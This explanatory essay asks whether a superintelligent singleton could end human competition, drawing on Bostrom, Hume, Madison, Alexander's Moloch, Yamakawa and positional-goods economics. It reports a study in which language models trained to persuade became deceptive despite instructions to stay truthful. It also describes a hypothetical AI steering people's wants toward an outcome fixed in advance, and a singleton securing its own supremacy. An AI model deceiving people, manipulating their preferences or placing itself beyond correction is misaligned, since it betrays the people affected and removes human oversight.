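# Would a Single Superintelligence End Human Competition by Controlling What People Want?

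## The scenario and the ways it could end competition

People have long debated what would happen if a single artificial intelligence (AI) system became too strong for anyone to resist. In the version most relevant to human conflict, no person, state or rival AI can overrule the system or switch it off. It decides who gets land, energy, housing and income. It also has some power over what people want, whether through persuasion, upbringing, control of what they see and hear, or direct intervention in the brain. Political thinkers have mostly taken competition among people as given and asked how to contain it. A ruler with both of these powers might be able to remove the cause of competition instead.

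### One system at the top

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Researchers define it differently. Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, has used a similar definition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects his definition as not really general, because it measures AI against humans and leaves out physical tasks such as walking. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores it on ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, memory and vision.

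In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. The scenario depends little on who is right, because a system that only matched people would still have equals.

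A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition against a rush to build such systems, defines it in much the same way, as an AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

Superintelligence is a level of ability, however, and does not guarantee control over others. Several superintelligences might hold one another in check, as great powers do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives this agency two powers: it can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government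 would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth, since they could still challenge it.

The definition doesn't specify who or what rules, or how. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom even counts a moral code that had spread everywhere and enforced itself, provided it was prescriptive enough to coordinate all of world society. People in a singleton may pursue many different goals of their own, and they may choose the singleton's goals by election. If the singleton is a superintelligent machine, it might only enforce a few background conditions, so that people would hardly notice it in daily life. A machine that rules by issuing orders is therefore only one possibility, and perhaps not the most likely.

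A singleton could hold both of Bostrom's powers in full without changing what anyone wants, since taxation and territory give it control over resources. The scenario adds control over what people want to these powers. Whether ending competition requires that addition depends on what "competition" and "demand" mean.

### Wants and effective demand

Saying that a ruler controls people's demands could mean that the ruler controls their wants or their effective demand. A want is something a person desires, whether or not they can pay for it. Effective demand is a want backed by the means to obtain the thing, such as money or a ration. Adam Smith illustrated the difference in *Of the Natural and Market Price of Commodities*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), with a very poor man who would like a coach and six horses. The man has a demand for one in some sense, but it is not what Smith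 called "effectual", because no one will ever bring a coach to market to satisfy it.

According to Smith, buyers start to compete when the supply of a commodity falls short of effective demand, the demand from people who can pay its usual price. Some of them offer more to avoid going without, and the price rises, which is why necessities become so expensive in a famine or a blockaded town. A poor man who wants a coach as much as anyone doesn't compete for it, because he can't pay the usual price.

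That gives a ruler who sets incomes and rations a quick way to stop the bidding. Suppose a hundred households want to live on a stretch of coast with room for forty. The ruler issues forty permits and forbids their sale. Effective demand now equals supply and nobody can outbid anybody, so a market survey would find no shortage, even though sixty households still want to live there.

They may also start to compete for the permits, by pleading, flattery or fraud. James Madison, one of the framers of the United States Constitution, saw this happen in ordinary politics. He wrote in *The Federalist 10* (1787) that dividing up taxes requires the most exact impartiality, yet hardly any act of a legislature gives the dominant party a greater temptation to trample on justice. A ruler whom no one could bribe or pressure might end that contest too. Competition would then have stopped as an activity,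 but the sixty households would still have the same wish as before, and a reason to resent the forty.

### What people compete for

How much a ruler could achieve by managing resources depends on what the rivals want. Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that human nature leads people to attack one another mainly for gain, safety and reputation. Without a common power that keeps everyone in awe, each person has reason to fear the others and therefore to strike first. An irresistible ruler removes this fear almost by definition, because nobody needs to forestall an attack that nobody could get away with. The desires for gain and reputation are harder to deal with, because they do not come from fear of attack.

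The philosopher Bertrand Russell drew up a longer list for his Nobel lecture. Russell (1950), in *What Desires Are Politically Important?*, named acquisitiveness, rivalry, vanity and the love of power as the desires that keep people active once they have eaten, and he thought that none of them could ever be fully gratified. With Hobbes's causes they suggest a rough division of what people compete for:

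- Resources are things such as food, land and energy, which people can use whatever their neighbours have.
- Rank is a place above others, in wealth, fame or esteem. A good whose value lies in having more of it than others do, or a higher place, is a positional good.
- Power is the ability to make other people do what they would rather not do.

A single object can serve more than one of these ends. Russell tells of the German Kaiser, who watched a British naval review and concluded that he must have a navy as good as his grandmother's. Ships are a resource, but he wanted them in order to match the British. People can also keep wanting resources after they no longer need them. Russell once took in two girls from Estonia who had nearly starved in a famine. They had plenty to eat in his house, but spent their free time stealing potatoes from neighbouring farms and hoarding them. These anecdotes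 show that such wants exist, but not how common they are.

Power is a special case in this scenario because the singleton permanently rules the world, so no general or party leader can hope to. People might still compete for lesser kinds of power, such as that of Russell's petty official, who gets more pleasure from refusing a building permit than from granting it. Positions like this would exist as long as the singleton left some people in charge of others, in offices, firms or households. If it left nobody in charge of anybody, the contest for power would end because no human would have any.

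### Three ways to end a conflict of wants

When two people want things they cannot both have, a ruler can supply more, ration what there is by force, or change what they want. All three methods were familiar in the eighteenth century, though governments then had only a limited ability to use them.

Hume imagined the first in *Of Justice* (1751), where nature is so generous that everyone has whatever the most voracious appetite could want. Nobody would then think of inventing property, since a person whose belongings were seized could simply reach for something equally valuable. People already treat air this way. The argument works for things that have an equally good substitute within reach, such as a loaf of bread, but it does not obviously work for first place in a race.

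Hume also imagined a change in what people want. Goods would stay as scarce as they are now, but each person would care as much about everyone else's interest as about their own. Property would again be useless, because nobody would need protection from anyone else. He thought families came close to this, and he noted that religious enthusiasts had often tried to hold their goods in common, until selfishness returned and they went back to separate property. Hume used both imagined changes to show that rules of justice exist because they are useful when goods are moderately scarce and people's generosity is limited. He wasn't recommending either change, but a sufficiently powerful ruler might try to bring them about.

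Hume doubted that rationing could keep people equal. If possessions were made equal, he argued, differences in skill and industry would soon make them unequal again. To prevent that, a government would have to watch for every inequality as it appeared and punish it severely. Hume thought so much authority would degenerate into tyranny, and that nobody in a society levelled in this way would have enough standing to exercise it. A superintelligent singleton would avoid the practical part of this objection, because it could do the watching and its authority would not depend on owning more than its subjects. Hume himself allowed that an infinitely intelligent being might govern by giving the largest possessions to the most virtuous, a rule humans could never apply because they cannot agree on who deserves what. His worry about tyranny still applies, and greater capacity for surveillance if anything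 makes it worse.

Madison approached the problem through faction, which he defined as a group of citizens whose shared passion or interest sets them against the rights of others or the good of the whole. He wrote that one can either control the effects of faction or remove its causes. A government can remove the causes by destroying liberty, which he thought worse than faction itself, or by giving every citizen the same opinions, passions and interests. He dismissed the second method as "impracticable" because people reason fallibly and differ in their abilities, and so will always hold different views and different amounts of property. The scenario assumes the second method is feasible, which removes Madison's main reason for not considering it further.

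His wording needs a correction here, because giving people the same passions will not make peace between them if they all want something only one can have. Hobbes argued that two people become enemies when they desire the same thing and cannot both enjoy it. A ruler would need to produce wants that can be met together, whether or not those wants are alike. Changing what a person wants, rather than supplying or refusing it, is called preference shaping.

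### Ten units of land

A small example shows how the three methods differ. Two people share an island with 10 units of land, and each wants 8. Together they want 16, so they are 6 short.

| What the ruler does | Land available | Each person gets | Each person wants | Total unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies more | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Rations equally | 10 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Changes the wants | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

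The ruler can supply more units by draining a marsh or building upward until there are 16, which ends the conflict. It can also ration, giving each person 5 and stopping either from taking more. The split need not be equal. If one person got 8 and the other 2, unmet wants would still total 6, as they would under any division that uses all the land and gives nobody more than 8. Force determines who bears the shortfall but doesn't reduce it. If the ruler gives each person a coupon for 5 units, effective demand falls to 10 and matches the supply, but the two people still want 16 between them.

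To change what the two people want, the ruler reduces their combined wants to 10 units. Both might come to want 5. Or one might go on wanting 8 while the other came to want only 2, and both would be content with the unequal split. A land register would look the same if the ruler had imposed that split by force. The only difference is that the person with 2 units would feel deprived if forced to accept them, but not if their wants had changed. The ruler still has to choose which of the two should give way, but people may not notice that choice as they would under rationing.

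A ruler could combine methods. For example, it could increase the land from 10 units to 12 and reduce what each of two people wants from 8 units to 6, which would leave enough land to satisfy both.

Now suppose that each person wants more land than the other has. At most one of them can be satisfied, because two holdings cannot each be larger than the other, and if they split the land equally, neither is satisfied. This is true whether the island has 10 units of land or 10 million.

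Abundance cannot help here, which leaves only rationing or preference shaping. The ruler can fix the holdings and prevent a fight, but then at least one person, and possibly both, will stay dissatisfied permanently. Or it can change what they want, and a small change can be enough. If each person came to want *no less* than the other instead of *more*, any equal division would satisfy both, whatever the size of the island. Contests for power can have the same form, since two people who each want the final say over the other cannot both be satisfied, however rich they are.

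People disagree about whether a ruler could or should do any of this. Some hold that only a single power can end the most destructive kinds of competition, such as arms races. Others expect people to keep competing for rank no matter how abundant goods become. Still others regard life under a master who could interfere at will as domination, even if the master is kind. People also disagree about whether one system could ever hold so much power, and whether it would have any reason to reshape human wants when it could serve or ignore them. If such a system ruled, it might answer to everyone, to a few people, or to nobody.

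## The case that only a single power can end destructive competition

One argument for a single ruling power is that unchecked competition could destroy most of what people value. Bostrom (2004) sets out this argument in detail in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He argues that past progress is no reason to trust evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, to keep improving life. That progress may have been luck. If life died out on 99.9% of planets before intelligent observers evolved, the observers on the remaining planets would still see unbroken progress in their own past. And even if progress was nearly inevitable until now, it need not continue.

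### Two bad outcomes

Bostrom's first scenario begins with mind uploading, a hypothetical technology that would scan a brain in fine detail and run a working copy of it on a computer. The resulting person, an upload, could make many copies of itself. If engineers also learned to split minds into modules and connect modules from different minds, an upload could hire one module to do its arithmetic, another to handle language, and eventually one to make its personal decisions. Uploads that preferred to do these things themselves might enjoy it, as some people enjoy growing their own vegetables, but they would be less efficient, and over time the uploads that outsourced would replace them.

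Bostrom calls these the mindless outsourcers, because the process might leave only modules trading with one another, with no whole minds and perhaps no consciousness. Such an economy could be richer and more inventive than any before it, yet have nobody in it to benefit. Bostrom thinks a conscious machine would matter too, so he isn't objecting to machines replacing biological humans. He also allows that modules may turn out to work best in bundles of roughly human size, which would block the scenario, but he sees no compelling reason to count on that.

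In his second scenario, which he calls "all work and no fun", the workers stay conscious but have nothing to enjoy. People like jokes, sex, dancing, sport and conversation for their own sake, and the inclination to do these things helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. If non-stop repetitive work became the better way to multiply, competition would favour those who did nothing else.

### Why present leisure may be temporary

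Most people today have some leisure despite such competition, which Bostrom explains by saying that human wants are out of step with present conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and hardly anyone does. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Humans also reproduce slowly. Average income can rise only when the economy grows faster than the population, and these two limits on population growth have helped make that possible.

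Neither limit on population growth has to last. The Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, had nine children per woman in the figures Bostrom cites, and such groups could become a larger share of the population. Uploads would also remove the biological delay, because a copy is an adult from the moment it exists. If uploads doubled every week, one would become more than eight billion in 33 weeks. No economy could grow that fast for long. Even a civilisation spreading through space in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate that rose only with the square of time, whereas unchecked copying is exponential. Income per head would fall until hardly anyone could afford another copy.

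Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as a form of display, the way the peacock's tail does because it proves the bird's fitness. Many natural displays exist to attract mates, and uploads would not need mates. Lenders already prefer bank statements to expensive watches as proof of wealth, and future creatures could hire an auditor to inspect a mind directly. Some displays are also pure waste. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, rival chiefs had vast amounts of wealth destroyed in public.

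Bostrom calls beings that keep their consciousness and their hobbies "eudaemonic agents", and he describes two ways others could outcompete them. These agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive without any fall in numbers while their share of the population and its wealth shrank towards zero. He regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because their rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives.

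A small advantage is enough for this. Suppose outsourcers start as 1% of all uploads and each leaves, on average, 10% more copies per generation than a eudaemonic upload does. Outsourcers are then 54% of the population after 50 generations and over 99% after 100, even if the number of eudaemonic uploads never falls.

### Changing what society rewards

Bostrom rejects the idea that the fitter type deserves to win. He argues that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than they were, but its victory wouldn't be a good thing. He sees only two remedies: stop the harmful types from arising, or change the conditions so that they don't win.

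Bostrom rejects prevention as a main strategy. Error-correcting codes could prevent copying mistakes, but new types would still appear whenever uploads recombined modules, added abilities, learned something or picked up a new idea. To stop all of that, a government might have to ban experimentation and freeze society. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive now would willingly copy themselves and give up leisure to have more descendants, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make them disappear. He would still use prevention in particular cases, such as laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

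The second remedy is to tax outsourcing and subsidise whole minds. In the example above, a tax that cancelled the outsourcers' 10% advantage would hold them at 1% of the population, and a subsidy for their rivals would make that share fall. Bostrom prefers a tax to a ban because outsourcing is the cheapest way to do many jobs, and a tax would let it continue where it was worth most. Outsourcers that kept to their own niche could also be useful, as other species are to humans.

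Bostrom gives several reasons why, without help from a government, people might fail to pay for eudaemonic lives even if they value them. Powerful outsourcers might steal from everyone else or get laws passed in their own favour. The values of the first eudaemonic agents might drift over the generations. There is also a free-rider problem, because a million people may all want such beings to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference and spends the money on something else.

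### Why the argument ends in a singleton

An ordinary state could try the tax but couldn't sustain it for long. If one of two rival powers adopts it and the other doesn't, the first keeps its eudaemonic majority but produces less, so the second grows faster and eventually dominates. The tax stops selection among individuals but not among powers. The first power may foresee this and drop the policy before it loses anything. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no outside competitor that could overtake it if it put something ahead of growth.

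Bostrom considers whether war could produce the same result. Advanced beings might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance, and any eudaemonic agents on the winning side would then be safe forever. But a permanent alliance that enforces basic laws on all its members is already a kind of singleton. Bostrom would prefer to create one without a war.

This conclusion depends on the bad outcomes being the default course of evolution, and Bostrom says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that. His singleton would change people's incentives and might forbid the creation of the most dangerous kinds of agent, but it would not need to change what any living person wants. A person who wants more land than a neighbour could still want it and compete for it within the rules. If the plan worked, it would end the kind of competition that eliminates worthwhile lives, and it could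 allow most other kinds to continue.

Over many generations, though, the difference between changing rewards and changing wants gets smaller. A tax that affects who can afford descendants also affects which wants will be common later, even if no individual's wants change. Bostrom goes further and suggests that a singleton could enforce its laws across space by giving every coloniser it sent out a fundamental desire to obey them, and requiring the colonisers to give their offspring the same desire. This is preference shaping, although these beings have no earlier wants to override.

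### Arms races and Moloch

A singleton might solve some problems that don't depend on uploads. In his note on singletons, Bostrom begins with arms races, which are costly even when they don't lead to war. Another problem is a race to colonise space. According to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, the competitors would burn up the resources they were racing to claim. A third is extreme inequality. A state, an elite group or one person might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. Bostrom admits that the winner might then form a singleton of its own, but argues that one created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

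The best-known popular version of the argument is Alexander's blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is an ancient god of child sacrifice, and Alexander takes the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg to describe situations in which competitors keep giving up things they value to gain an edge. Anyone who makes the sacrifice gets ahead, and the others must copy them or disappear. In the end, everyone is in roughly the same relative position as before and has lost what they gave up.

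In his example of the rats, the first few to reach an island full of food have time to make art. Their descendants fill the island, and food runs short. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it dies out. In another example, a country requires all its citizens to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and to join in killing anyone who refuses or who fails to enforce the rule. Even if every citizen hates the rule, nobody can safely be the first to stop.

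Alexander names four things that hold such traps in check today: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers and voters, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three and doubts that human coordination will be strong enough to compensate. A well-run country can't escape by itself because it still has to compete with other countries. His answer is a "Gardener" over the entire universe, a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress every rival. He acknowledges that a central authority able to end the traps might also turn out to be a ruler like Stalin.

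There is some experimental evidence for the basic mechanism. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Dishonesty rose along with success:

| Contest | Gain for the model | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
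| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The audiences were simulated, so the exact figures may not hold for real ones, but the pattern matches the one Alexander describes. Stopping it doesn't necessarily require a singleton, since an ordinary government can enforce a law against false advertising, which takes away the reward for lying.

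In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) says that Alexander's essay conflates two problems. In an arms race, every side would prefer smaller arsenals, so every side has a reason to accept a credible agreement. Other conflicts can't be resolved by agreement. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and so would refuse any deal to slow down. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Someone would have to prevent such agents from arising or stop them from growing.

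This weakens the claim that only a singleton can end destructive competition. Treaties with good verification might be enough for arms races, the most familiar problem. A singleton looks more necessary against locusts or Bostrom's outsourcers, but these cases are more speculative. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of constraint on competition. He also finds the prospect frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

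Others think competition is less destructive to begin with. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander treats people as 100% selfish, and that niceness can win if they are just 95% selfish. This reply has some force when applied to traps among people as they are now, but less against Bostrom, who worries that competition will change which kinds of beings exist, and so how selfish they are.

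In a talk published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge observes that plankton compete about as fiercely as anything alive, yet no single super-plankton has replaced the rest. When one species does very well, others gain by specialising against it, which tends to preserve variety. He also argues that competition produced kindness and friendship, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. This requires many agents with roughly equal power, so that they can band together against a bully. A singleton removes that condition, so no one can check the ruler.

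Bostrom could accept most of this history. He agrees that evolution produced the things people value, and doubts only that it will keep favouring them. Millidge concedes that the conditions might not hold among AIs, whose power could be very unequal, and that a world of many cooperating AIs might still merge into one. Millidge's argument therefore gives a reason to keep power spread out for as long as possible, but it does not guarantee that competition will stay benign.

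### An AI that keeps the peace

Bostrom and Alexander say little about how a ruling AI would deal with a quarrel between people. Hiroshi Yamakawa, of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit, makes a more concrete proposal in *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society* (2019). He notes that technology is putting destructive power into more and more hands, while the United Nations and international law have failed to end war. He suggests that a society of AI agents could do better by observing what individuals and groups value, providing them with benefits, persuading and educating them, and arbitrating their conflicts on the basis of values common to all humanity.

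He sets three conditions:

1. The AI system runs continuously and stably.
2. It has a way to intervene that keeps the peace among humans, based on a common value or values.
3. There is some minimum common value on which all of human society can agree. He suggests the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as a candidate.

The paper is a thought experiment about the first condition. Humans send a team of AI agents to make a distant planet habitable. All the agents share this goal, but each develops smaller goals to suit its own task and surroundings, and these conflict. Messages arrive late, agents differ in how well they understand one another, and checking every goal against every other takes a lot of computation. Similar agents therefore form groups, and the groups start to compete for resources.

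Yamakawa would solve this with a goal-management system. When two agents clash, a third judges whose goal contributes more to the common one, and both must accept the decision. If an agent's goals no longer fit the common goal and it can't repair them itself, another agent works out and assigns new ones. In an emergency, the system can shut an agent down. Yamakawa assumes that the agents never lie or betray one another. He thinks people are harder to reconcile, because their deaths are permanent, they need others of their kind to reproduce, and they judge strangers' intentions by appearance.

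This gives some support to the first condition, but the second and third are the hard ones for human competition, and the paper leaves them open. The AI agents are kept at peace by being assigned new goals, which means controlling what they want, and that method can't simply be transferred to people. For humans, Yamakawa mentions only arbitration, persuasion and education, and it matters a great deal which of these is used.

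In the earlier example, a hundred households want to live on a coast with room for forty. An AI arbitrator could ration the places without changing what anyone wants. Or it could truthfully tell all hundred households that the coast is likely to flood. Some would check the claim and change their minds, and others would decide that the view is worth the risk. This would be ordinary persuasion, because nobody has decided in advance how many households must change their minds.

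Now suppose the AI's task is to make exactly sixty households lose interest. It studies each family and tries one message after another until enough of them give up. Every message might be true, and no one is threatened, but the AI is controlling what they want because it chose the result in advance and responds to each refusal by trying something else. Rival sources of advice would make this harder, but a singleton could silence them. Education is harder to judge than persuasion, since a child raised not to care about the sea has no earlier wish to compare with the new one.

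If the system has to guarantee peace, as Yamakawa's second condition requires, it can't depend on arguments that people are free to reject. Either its rulings must guarantee peace even when people remain unpersuaded, or its persuasion must become too effective to resist. Yamakawa raises the related worry that human operators might manipulate the system's arbitration for their own purposes.

### What could go wrong with one ruler

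In his note on singletons, Bostrom states the main objection to his own idea. Any government can turn bad, but if a singleton does, the whole civilisation goes bad too. The essay *Singleton: the risks and benefits of one world governments* describes the same trade-off, arguing that a world government would reduce the risks of nuclear war and pandemics, but that a stable world tyranny backed by mass surveillance would itself be an existential risk, meaning one that could permanently ruin humanity's future.

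A world of many states also has ways to limit the damage when one of them fails. Bostrom lists several: competitors may overtake or invade a state that stagnates, its people can leave, inventions made elsewhere eventually reach it, and its reformers can copy more successful neighbours. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" is an extreme case. It lasted less than thirteen years, as Econlib's *What the Future* (2005) notes, and ended in military defeat by other countries, which would not have existed under a singleton.

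Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies and regions within it, which would give people somewhere to move and other ways of life to learn from. But this applies only to a singleton that is already good, or at least willing to learn. A bad one could close the borders between its regions, or make them all alike, and nobody would be able to stop it.

His argument about bureaucracy is stronger. A world government might add layers of officials and waste, but a superintelligent machine need not be rigid, unimaginative or prone to meddling just because large human organisations often are. Whether the benefits of coordination would outweigh the drawbacks depends on how the singleton is built and how serious the problems are. He accepts that trying to create a singleton by force could be dangerous while other powers are strong enough to resist, but adds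 that trying to prevent one can be dangerous too.

Hanson has a different worry, which would apply even to a ruler everyone liked. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that weak government may be a large part of why societies have competed so much, and that this competition weeded out customs that didn't work. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world run by futarchy, his proposal for choosing policies by betting markets on which would best achieve agreed goals. If this government aimed to last as long as possible and keep residents pleased, it might be very good at blocking rivals while the culture drifted and the population shrank comfortably towards extinction. Bostrom wants a singleton because competition might select for the wrong things, but Hanson fears that without competition nothing would select against a pleasant way of life that was slowly failing, and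 contented residents would have little reason to notice.

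## The case that rivalry would outlast abundance

Bostrom's singleton would remove the pressure to compete to survive. But people also compete when nothing threatens them. If a ruler gave everyone a good house and a comfortable income, people might still compete as hard as before, because many of their wants are about rank.

### Goods that growth cannot multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in 1976 for things that only a few people can have, such as the top job in a firm, and things that lose their value through crowding, such as a quiet beach that everyone can afford to visit. He compared the result to a crowd watching a parade. One person who stands on tiptoe sees better, but if everyone stands on tiptoe, nobody sees better. University degrees can work in the same way. When more applicants have one, employers start asking for a higher degree, and students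 spend extra years studying without getting ahead of other applicants.

Another economist, Robert Frank, argues that some goods are more positional than others. He asks people to choose between a house of 4,000 square feet where the neighbours have 6,000, and a house of 3,000 where the neighbours have 2,000. Most choose the smaller house. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday when others get six than two weeks when others get one. Frank concludes that people spend too much on houses and too little on leisure, because each family that moves to a bigger house makes its neighbours' houses seem smaller. His remedy is a steeply progressive tax on spending, which would reduce this competition without changing what anyone wants.

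The economist Betsey Stevenson reports in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, and that people in richer countries are happier than people in poorer ones by a similar margin for the same percentage difference in income. This is evidence that rank isn't all that matters, because if it were, making everyone richer would make nobody happier. Each extra dollar adds less than the one before, but Stevenson finds no clear point at which more income stops helping, though she says one might exist. So abundance would probably do people a lot of good, even if they went on competing, and they might keep wanting more of it for a long time.

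Their wants would then run up against physical limits. However productive machines become, only so much land, energy and matter is within reach at any one time. Where many people and firms trade with one another, prices will mostly determine who gets it, because traders learn from prices how much others want a thing and what it costs to provide. This would be true even if AIs did all the trading and people never saw a price.

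The exception is an economy that a single AI system plans entirely. A singleton could do this and replace prices with its own calculations, but it would still have to refuse some requests. In the earlier example of the coast, sixty households would be disappointed whether the ruler auctioned the places or assigned them. Prices might also return without the ruler's help. Once people can trade their permits for favours or rations, the terms they agree on are prices, and the ruler would have to forbid private exchange to get rid of them.

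### Wanting what others cannot have

Some people value a thing more because others can't have it. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) models a buyer's value for a good as their own taste for it, plus a bonus if someone who wants it more has to go without. The bonus is the gap between the two people's tastes multiplied by α, which measures how much the buyer cares about being ahead. Suppose a print is worth $4 to one person for its own sake and $10 to another who can't buy it. If α is 0.5, the first person will pay up to $4 + 0.5 × $6 = $7. If the second person gets a print too, the first person's value returns to $4.

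They tested the idea in four experiments. In the first, 118 people in a university laboratory each wrote down the most they would pay for a T-shirt designed for the study. The experimenter then drew a price at random and sold a shirt at that price to everyone who had offered more, so nobody was bidding against anybody else. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to choose a few people and publicly barred them from buying. The median offer was $5 in those sessions and $2.50 in the others.

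The second experiment, with 274 people, auctioned a single shirt in each group. When the die removed two people from a group of six, the remaining four bid nearly 60% more on average than the members of a full group of six, although economists normally expect fewer bidders to mean lower bids. The effect mostly disappeared when the experimenters removed the people who had said they wanted the shirt least. This fits the model, because getting the shirt would give the remaining bidders no reason to feel superior to those people.

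The other two experiments took place online and anonymously, so showing off is an unlikely explanation. In one, 446 people made offers for a print of a painting by one of the researchers. Each was in a group with three others, and coin flips would decide which of the three could buy. Some participants knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did. They offered 68 cents more when all three might be shut out than when only one might be, on top of an average of $3.67. Participants who knew that the others wanted it less did not change their offers significantly. In the last experiment, 100 people made offers for the same print. Their median offer was $4 if everyone could buy it, and $6 if the computer would pick only 60 of them at random to buy it.

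A ruler that printed a copy for everybody would therefore take away part of what many of these buyers were paying for. Among the participants who knew that the others were at least as keen, 51% offered more as the chance of exclusion grew, 29% offered the same, and 20% offered less. The stakes were only a few dollars, however, and what people offer for a T-shirt is a poor guide to how they would behave over a career or a family home.

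### What a machine cannot make more of

Imas thinks AI will push people towards goods whose value depends on the person who made them. *What will be scarce?* describes a later experiment that Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. The descriptions of the prints differed in how much AI had contributed. People valued a human-made picture 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, but an AI-generated picture only 21% more. Imas suggests people see anything AI makes as repeatable, however few copies the seller promises.

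Imas expects the rest of the economy to follow the pattern of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% today. Food became cheap, and because people could eat only so much of it, they spent the savings on other things. If AI makes most manufactured goods and routine services cheap too, he predicts that people will spend more on teachers, nurses, craftsmen, performers and others whose presence is part of what the customer wants. A superintelligence could paint a million pictures in the style of a living artist, but the artist's own time would still be limited. People would continue to compete for it, perhaps more fiercely as everyone became richer.

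Luxury firms already sell human effort in this way. *Why luxury brands are selling a future without AI* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes a holiday advertisement by the luggage maker Rimowa, which used puppets that took about 200 hours each to make. The company then released film of the artists at work. The article also cites a study in which people were less likely to click on a Chanel advertisement after learning that AI had made it, though this knowledge made no significant difference for Victoria's Secret.

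People prefer human work less reliably when they are not buying luxuries. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many studies in which people gave the same painting or piece of music lower ratings if they believed a machine had made it. But ratings don't always predict what people will pay. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the start of a short story, labelled as written by a human or an AI, and asked how much money or effort they would give to read the rest. People offered about as much for the story when it was labelled as AI-written as when it was labelled as human-written. Afterwards, almost 40% said they would have paid less for a story by an AI, the two researchers wrote in Stuff (2025).

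Real buyers went further when an online image marketplace began to admit AI-generated work, according to a study by Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business. They turned to the AI images, and the number of human-made images on offer fell sharply. Someone who needs a picture for a brochure has little reason to care who made it. Imas's prediction looks strongest for things people buy partly to stand out, and for services such as nursing or teaching, where they want another person present. These may be a smaller part of life than he expects, but a generous ruler would have the least to offer there.

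### One ladder or many

Vlad Tarko of the University of Arizona argues in *Polycentric status contests* (2026) that a contest for rank does less harm when there are many separate rankings. He accepts Hirsch's and Frank's worry that status contests become more prominent as societies get richer, and he classifies positional goods to explain why some of these contests are worse than others. He then models how suppliers respond when the price of a positional good rises, and he is more optimistic than Hirsch about the results. He predicts that markets will tend to break up the worst kinds of positional good into competing hierarchies, make some others disappear, and turn the most damaging status contests into contests for prestige that bring wider benefits. He argues that governments, by contrast, often prop up a single hierarchy.

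Suppose a town has one club, and membership is the only sign of high status. As the fee rises, somebody can make money by opening a rival club, and others may decide they would rather be known for their gardens or their chess. Ranking a thousand people on a hundred different scales creates a hundred first places instead of one. If the government gives the old club a royal charter and reserves public offices for its members, the new clubs are worth much less and everyone goes back to competing to join the old one.

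A singleton could be the worst case of this. It would have a monopoly on public honours, and people might value its opinion of them above any human's, since it would know more about them than anyone else could. If it published a ranking of everybody, few could ignore it. Willemyns's *At least you're likable* discusses a fictional world, "Nosedive", in which everyone pursues a place in a single master ranking.

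But a singleton could monopolise force without controlling whom people esteem. If it enforced a few basic laws and did not share its opinions of people, they would be free to start as many clubs, sports and schools of painting as they liked. *Positional Goods and Upstream Agency* draws attention to the people who supply positional goods or give them their value, whom philosophers have tended to overlook in favour of the competitors. In this scenario the singleton would have the most influence of that kind, because it could decide how many prizes there were and whether a prize brought anything besides esteem.

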